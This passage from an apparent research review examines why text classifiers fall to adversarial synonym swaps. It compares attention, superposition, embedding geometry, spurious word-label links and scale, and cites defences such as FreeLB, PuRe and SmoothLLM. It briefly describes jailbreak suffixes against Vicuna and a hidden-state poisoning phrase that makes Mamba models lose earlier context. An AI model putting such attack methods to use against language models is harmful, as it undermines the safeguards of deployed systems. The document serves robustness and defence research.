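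Defences that leave the attention formula alone achieve gains of similar size. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 18 points on AG News, and robust averaging raised it by 20. Text-CRS came within one point of ART on IMDB. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the answers. With its strongest random swaps, it lowered the success rate of existing jailbreak suffixes against ordinary Vicuna to 0.9%. Since defences at the input, in training and in attention can all help, the success of a defence in one of these places is weak evidence that the problem starts there.

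If TextFooler's stored texts are a fair test, FreeLB made BERT much better at handling altered words on ReClor but left its attention just as easy to disrupt. The model did almost as well on those texts as on unaltered ones, yet HackAttend still succeeded against it every time. S-Attend showed nearly the same pattern.

The poor results of L2 attention are also inconclusive. The design changes which tokens attend to each other and lowers clean accuracy, so its failure doesn't rule out attention as a cause of the sensitivity. A more informative experiment would attack a defended and an undefended model while holding the attention weights in both at their values for the original text. If the defence works by stabilizing the weights, fixing them should help the undefended model much more than the defended one.

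L2 attention, both penalties, random masking, random weights and robust averaging all still produce weights that add up to 1, so raising one weight means lowering others. They can test whether attention is too sensitive, but not whether softmax's normalization is the cause. Sigmoid attention's weights have no fixed total. A much more direct test of softmax would be to fine-tune a sigmoid model and a softmax model on the same reviews, then run a new word-swap search against each.

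## Causes of vulnerability outside attention

Word swaps fool classifiers that have no self-attention at least as easily as they fool BERT. In 2019, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and two models without self-attention, an LSTM and a convolutional network that looks for patterns in groups of three to five neighbouring words. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the attack.

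| Texts | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Real and fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

BERT kept the most accuracy on every dataset, and TextFooler had to replace a larger share of the words to change BERT's predictions. But BERT had 12 layers and extensive pretraining, while the LSTM had one layer, so self-attention may not explain the difference. On SNLI, an entailment task like MultiNLI, BERT's advantage almost disappeared. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% for BERT and from 84.3% to 3.5% for InferSent, an LSTM-based model.

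Self-attention could still contribute to the weakness in models that have it, because two networks can misread the same text for different reasons.

### Newer models without attention

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports similar results for three other word-swap attacks on IMDB. The attacks reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.7% to between 0.6% and 2.6%, and an LSTM's from 89.1% to between 0.2% and 1.6%.

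They also tested S4, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. S4 classified 88.1% of unaltered reviews correctly. Training with a penalty on sensitivity improved its accuracy under attack, but only to 52.6% under TextFooler and 42.6% under PSO, which searches a different dictionary for replacement words.

Bouri and Saoud left Mamba, a more recent state-space model, to future work, and no one seems to have compared it with a matched transformer under the same word swaps yet. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied a different attack, in which a short phrase makes Mamba lose information from earlier in the prompt, and found no such collapse in pure transformers.

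*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) reports that classical detectors of scam text messages degraded sharply as attacks intensified, while transformers held up fairly well except when the attack changed a message's structure. Heavy character disguises hurt XLM-RoBERTa more than mBERT, which the study links to sharper attention. But the two models differ in more than their attention, so this is weak evidence for the link.

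Bouri and Saoud derived their penalty for LSTM, convolutional and S4 layers, not for attention, but it also raised the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier under attack by TextFooler from 10.3% to 90.6%. ART, the related penalty on attention, reached 85.3% on the same task. The doubts about ART's figures apply here too, but if both results are reliable, a defence can work very well without targeting attention.

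### Attacks that transfer between architectures

Word swaps chosen to fool BERT should rarely fool an LSTM if they mainly exploit attention weights, but many should fool both models if both learned the same weak cues from the data.

Adversarial texts transferred only partly between models. On IMDB, the texts that Jin and colleagues made to fool BERT reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 84.1% and the LSTM's to 85.1%, about 5 percentage points below their usual levels. Texts made to fool the convolutional network lowered BERT's accuracy only slightly, to 90.2%. Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where texts made to fool BERT reduced InferSent's accuracy to 58.2%.

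Later attacks transferred better on reviews too. In *LimeAttack* (2023), short film reviews altered to fool BERT cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 80.7% to 58.5% and an LSTM's from 78.0% to 58.4%. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), an LSTM correctly classified 52.5% of Yelp reviews altered to fool BERT, and BERT correctly classified 56.7% of those altered to fool the LSTM. Guessing would give 50%.

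Every competent classifier should change its answer when a word swap reverses a text's meaning, so high transfer rates between models can also reflect correct behavior. Transfer rates therefore overstate the weakness that models share unless human readers confirm that each altered text kept its meaning.

The broadest comparison, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), found that attacks transferred better within a family of models than between families. BERT and its relatives were also harder to fool with texts made to attack other families. This pattern is consistent with a weakness specific to transformers, but it could also come from tokenizers and pretraining data that members of a family share. The study found that the type of input affects transfer, and that models that read words or word pieces were more vulnerable to transferred attacks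 than models that did not.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that really predict the label but that a tiny edit can change. Training a model only for accuracy doesn't penalize it for using such patterns, even if people can't perceive them. Since the patterns come from the data, models with different architectures should learn many of the same ones, which would explain why attacks transfer between models.

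Their best-known experiment used images. They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then labelled the pictures with that class. The new labels looked like mistakes to a person, yet a network trained on these pictures could classify ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes, which a purely accidental flaw in the first network would not have provided.

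*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) applies the idea to text. It adds a layer after BERT that restricts how much information reaches the classifier, in the hope that fragile features will be lost first. Accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler rose from 2.7% to 37.1%. The classifier also relied more on words that matched the sentiment of the whole sentence.

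That second result fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which features the layer removed. The layer could also have filtered out disturbances that began in the attention weights, because it acts on all of BERT's output. A text version of the relabelling experiment would be more convincing. If a network trained on reviews with misleading synonym swaps and matching wrong labels could classify ordinary reviews, the swaps would have to carry real information about sentiment.

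### Features that share directions

A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference, and it usually stays small because only a few features are active at a time. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. A normal text that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of only 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as activating feature j itself.

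Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they controlled the number of dimensions. They derived the most damaging change to an input from the directions of the classes. Standard gradient attacks produced almost the same change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the attack formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the formula gives the most damaging direction whether or not the features overlap.

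Removing the overlap is a better test. Stevinson and colleagues did this by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

Another experiment changed the data but kept the architecture the same. When input features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the features differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. Strong correlations between features forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and this rose to 98%. An explanation based only on architecture would not predict this difference. However, the experiment measured how well attacks transfer, not how vulnerable each network is.

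The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer. When the ten classes of CIFAR-10 shared two dimensions, the overlap between classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes, compared with 0.16 when they shared ten. The narrowest network classified 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the widest 89.3%. A convolutional network showed the same rise in overlap with less loss of accuracy, so neither attention nor low accuracy can fully explain the trend.

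Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training lowered both. But vulnerability dropped at one stage when the features formed opposite pairs, so it also depends on how the features are arranged.

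They had to estimate superposition indirectly in ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's vectors from a small number of separate features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Because they couldn't change superposition directly, they showed only that training for robustness affects this measure, not that reducing superposition makes a real network robust.

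None of these experiments used text. Features in language models do have to share dimensions, since Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. But the attack in the example requires fine control over many features at once. An attacker can get that control by adjusting pixels, whereas a synonym attack is limited to a few dozen fixed replacements per word. Superposition may therefore explain less of the vulnerability in text than in images.

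### The geometry of embeddings

Replacing a word can also cause a misclassification by moving the text's vectors into a region with few training examples. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) found that the embeddings of adversarial texts tend to fall outside the region occupied by those of natural texts. Moving these embeddings back towards that region before classification improved robustness without lowering accuracy on unaltered texts.

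Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, instead change the shape of the space. In many language models, token vectors point largely in one common direction. Their method, PuRe, finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest share of a text's token vectors, measured by squared length, and removes it from the final layer:

X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Each row of X is one token's vector. One hypothesis is that a more even spread leaves fewer directions in which a small change can cross the boundary between labels. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 film reviews.

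| Model | Unaltered | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| BERT with PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PuRe, one direction removed | 91.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 with PuRe, three directions removed | 91.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 with PuRe, five directions removed | 87.6% | 13.7% |

If the geometric account is right, PuRe should help most when one direction dominates. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single dimension dominated BERT-type models, while several dimensions contributed in GPT-2. The much smaller gain in Qwen2.5, which generates text like GPT-2, fits this account, though the models also differ in size and training.

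However, PuRe changes more than geometry. It also combines the token vectors through an extra attention step and finds v₁ with a randomized calculation. Randomness can disturb the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on, so part of the gain may come from making TextFooler's search less effective. Wang and colleagues also mention research in which a less even spread improved performance on ordinary tasks, so an even spread isn't always better.

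Like the information bottleneck, both defences act on vectors that have already passed through attention, so their success doesn't reveal where the error began.

### Spurious links between words and labels

Fine-tuning can teach a classifier accidental associations between words and labels. Suppose "camerawork" appears four times as often in positive training reviews as in negative ones, only because of which films the reviewers covered, while "photography" appears equally often in both. A classifier with no attention or hidden layers, which just sums the log odds of each word, adds log 4, or about 1.39, for "camerawork" and nothing for "photography". Replacing "camerawork" with "photography" therefore lowers a review's score by 1.39, which changes the label from positive to negative if the score was less than 1.39 above the threshold.

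These associations overlap with fragile features, but a fragile feature still predicts labels on new data from the same source, while a spurious association may not hold even in reviews of other films. On either account, changing the training data should change which swaps work, even if the architecture stays the same.

There is less direct evidence that spurious links make models vulnerable to word-swap attacks than there is for the other causes. Jin and colleagues mention Niven and Kao's earlier finding that BERT picks up statistical cues from particular words. In Jin and colleagues' own tests, all three architectures kept the most accuracy on the news dataset, and TextFooler could turn a real article into a "fake" one much more easily than the reverse. A pattern shared by three such different networks probably comes from the task or the data.

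They also retrained BERT after adding adversarial texts with the correct labels to its training data. Accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Changing the data helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The gains also don't show that spurious links caused the vulnerability, because the added texts could have taught BERT to cope with awkward wording in general.

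A more specific test would balance the training set so that each word and its synonyms appeared equally often with every label. If spurious links were the main cause, swapping those words should then no longer change the predictions of either BERT or an LSTM. The artificial task of Vasudeva and colleagues, described earlier, supports the general idea, because changing how often the clues appeared led the same softmax model to learn a different rule.

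### The effect of scale

The explanations imply different effects of model size. Varre and colleagues found that extra heads and layers made a small transformer more robust to swaps of its most-attended tokens, which suggests that larger models should be less vulnerable if concentrated attention is the cause. If superposition is the cause, a wider model should be less vulnerable when it stores the same features with less overlap, but not when it uses the extra room for more features. If the cause is misleading cues in the fine-tuning data, a larger model could learn them too.

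In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on six classification tasks. Their main attack added ten tokens chosen using gradients. On IMDB, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

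The same models showed different trends on different tasks, so robustness must depend on the task and its training data as well as on model size. The attack appended meaningless tokens, so the results may not carry over directly to synonym swaps, but Howe and colleagues cite one study of word substitutions in which larger models were somewhat more robust.

Results for typos are similarly mixed. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and found that robustness depended on training data, architecture and task as well as size. The mT5 models were the most robust, probably because of their large training set, while the decoder-only models BLOOM and Falcon were more vulnerable. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) reports that typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B had similar effects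 on larger models, including Vicuna-33B. All of these models are transformers, so the similar effects could equally come from a shared weakness in attention, in the training data or in how tokenizers split misspelled words.

### How the causes combine

These causes can all contribute to the same mistake. If a swap acts only through the content path of a single attention head, it changes the classifier's lead for the correct label by

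p × w · (v′ − v)

where p is the attention weight on the token, v and v′ are its old and new value vectors, and w is the direction that separates the correct label from its rival. Attention sets p, and the features that the network reads from the two words determine the rest.

If the lead is 1 and the swap makes w · (v′ − v) equal to −2, an attention weight of 0.6 lowers the lead by 1.2, which flips the label. A weight of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.6, so the label stays the same.

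Training data can influence both a token's attention weight and its value vector. Varre and colleagues showed that training raises the attention score of a token that is more useful than average, and a spurious cue is useful as long as it predicts the training labels. A word like "camerawork" could therefore gain both a high attention weight and a value vector that strongly favours one label. Replacing it with a synonym that lacks the cue would then change the model's output substantially.

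Superposition can also affect attention. Stevinson and colleagues note that each attention head projects token vectors into a much smaller space, and they cite evidence that features overlap there. A new word could then match a query partly because of an unrelated feature, which would raise its attention score. Overlapping features would then be the cause of the error, although it would pass through the attention weights.

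This makes it hard to determine how much each cause contributes. In the example, halving either the attention weight or the difference between the value vectors prevents the flip, so an experimenter who tried only one of these changes could attribute the whole effect to that one factor. When separate experiments test attention, features and training data, the shares of successful attacks attributed to each can therefore add up to more than 100%.
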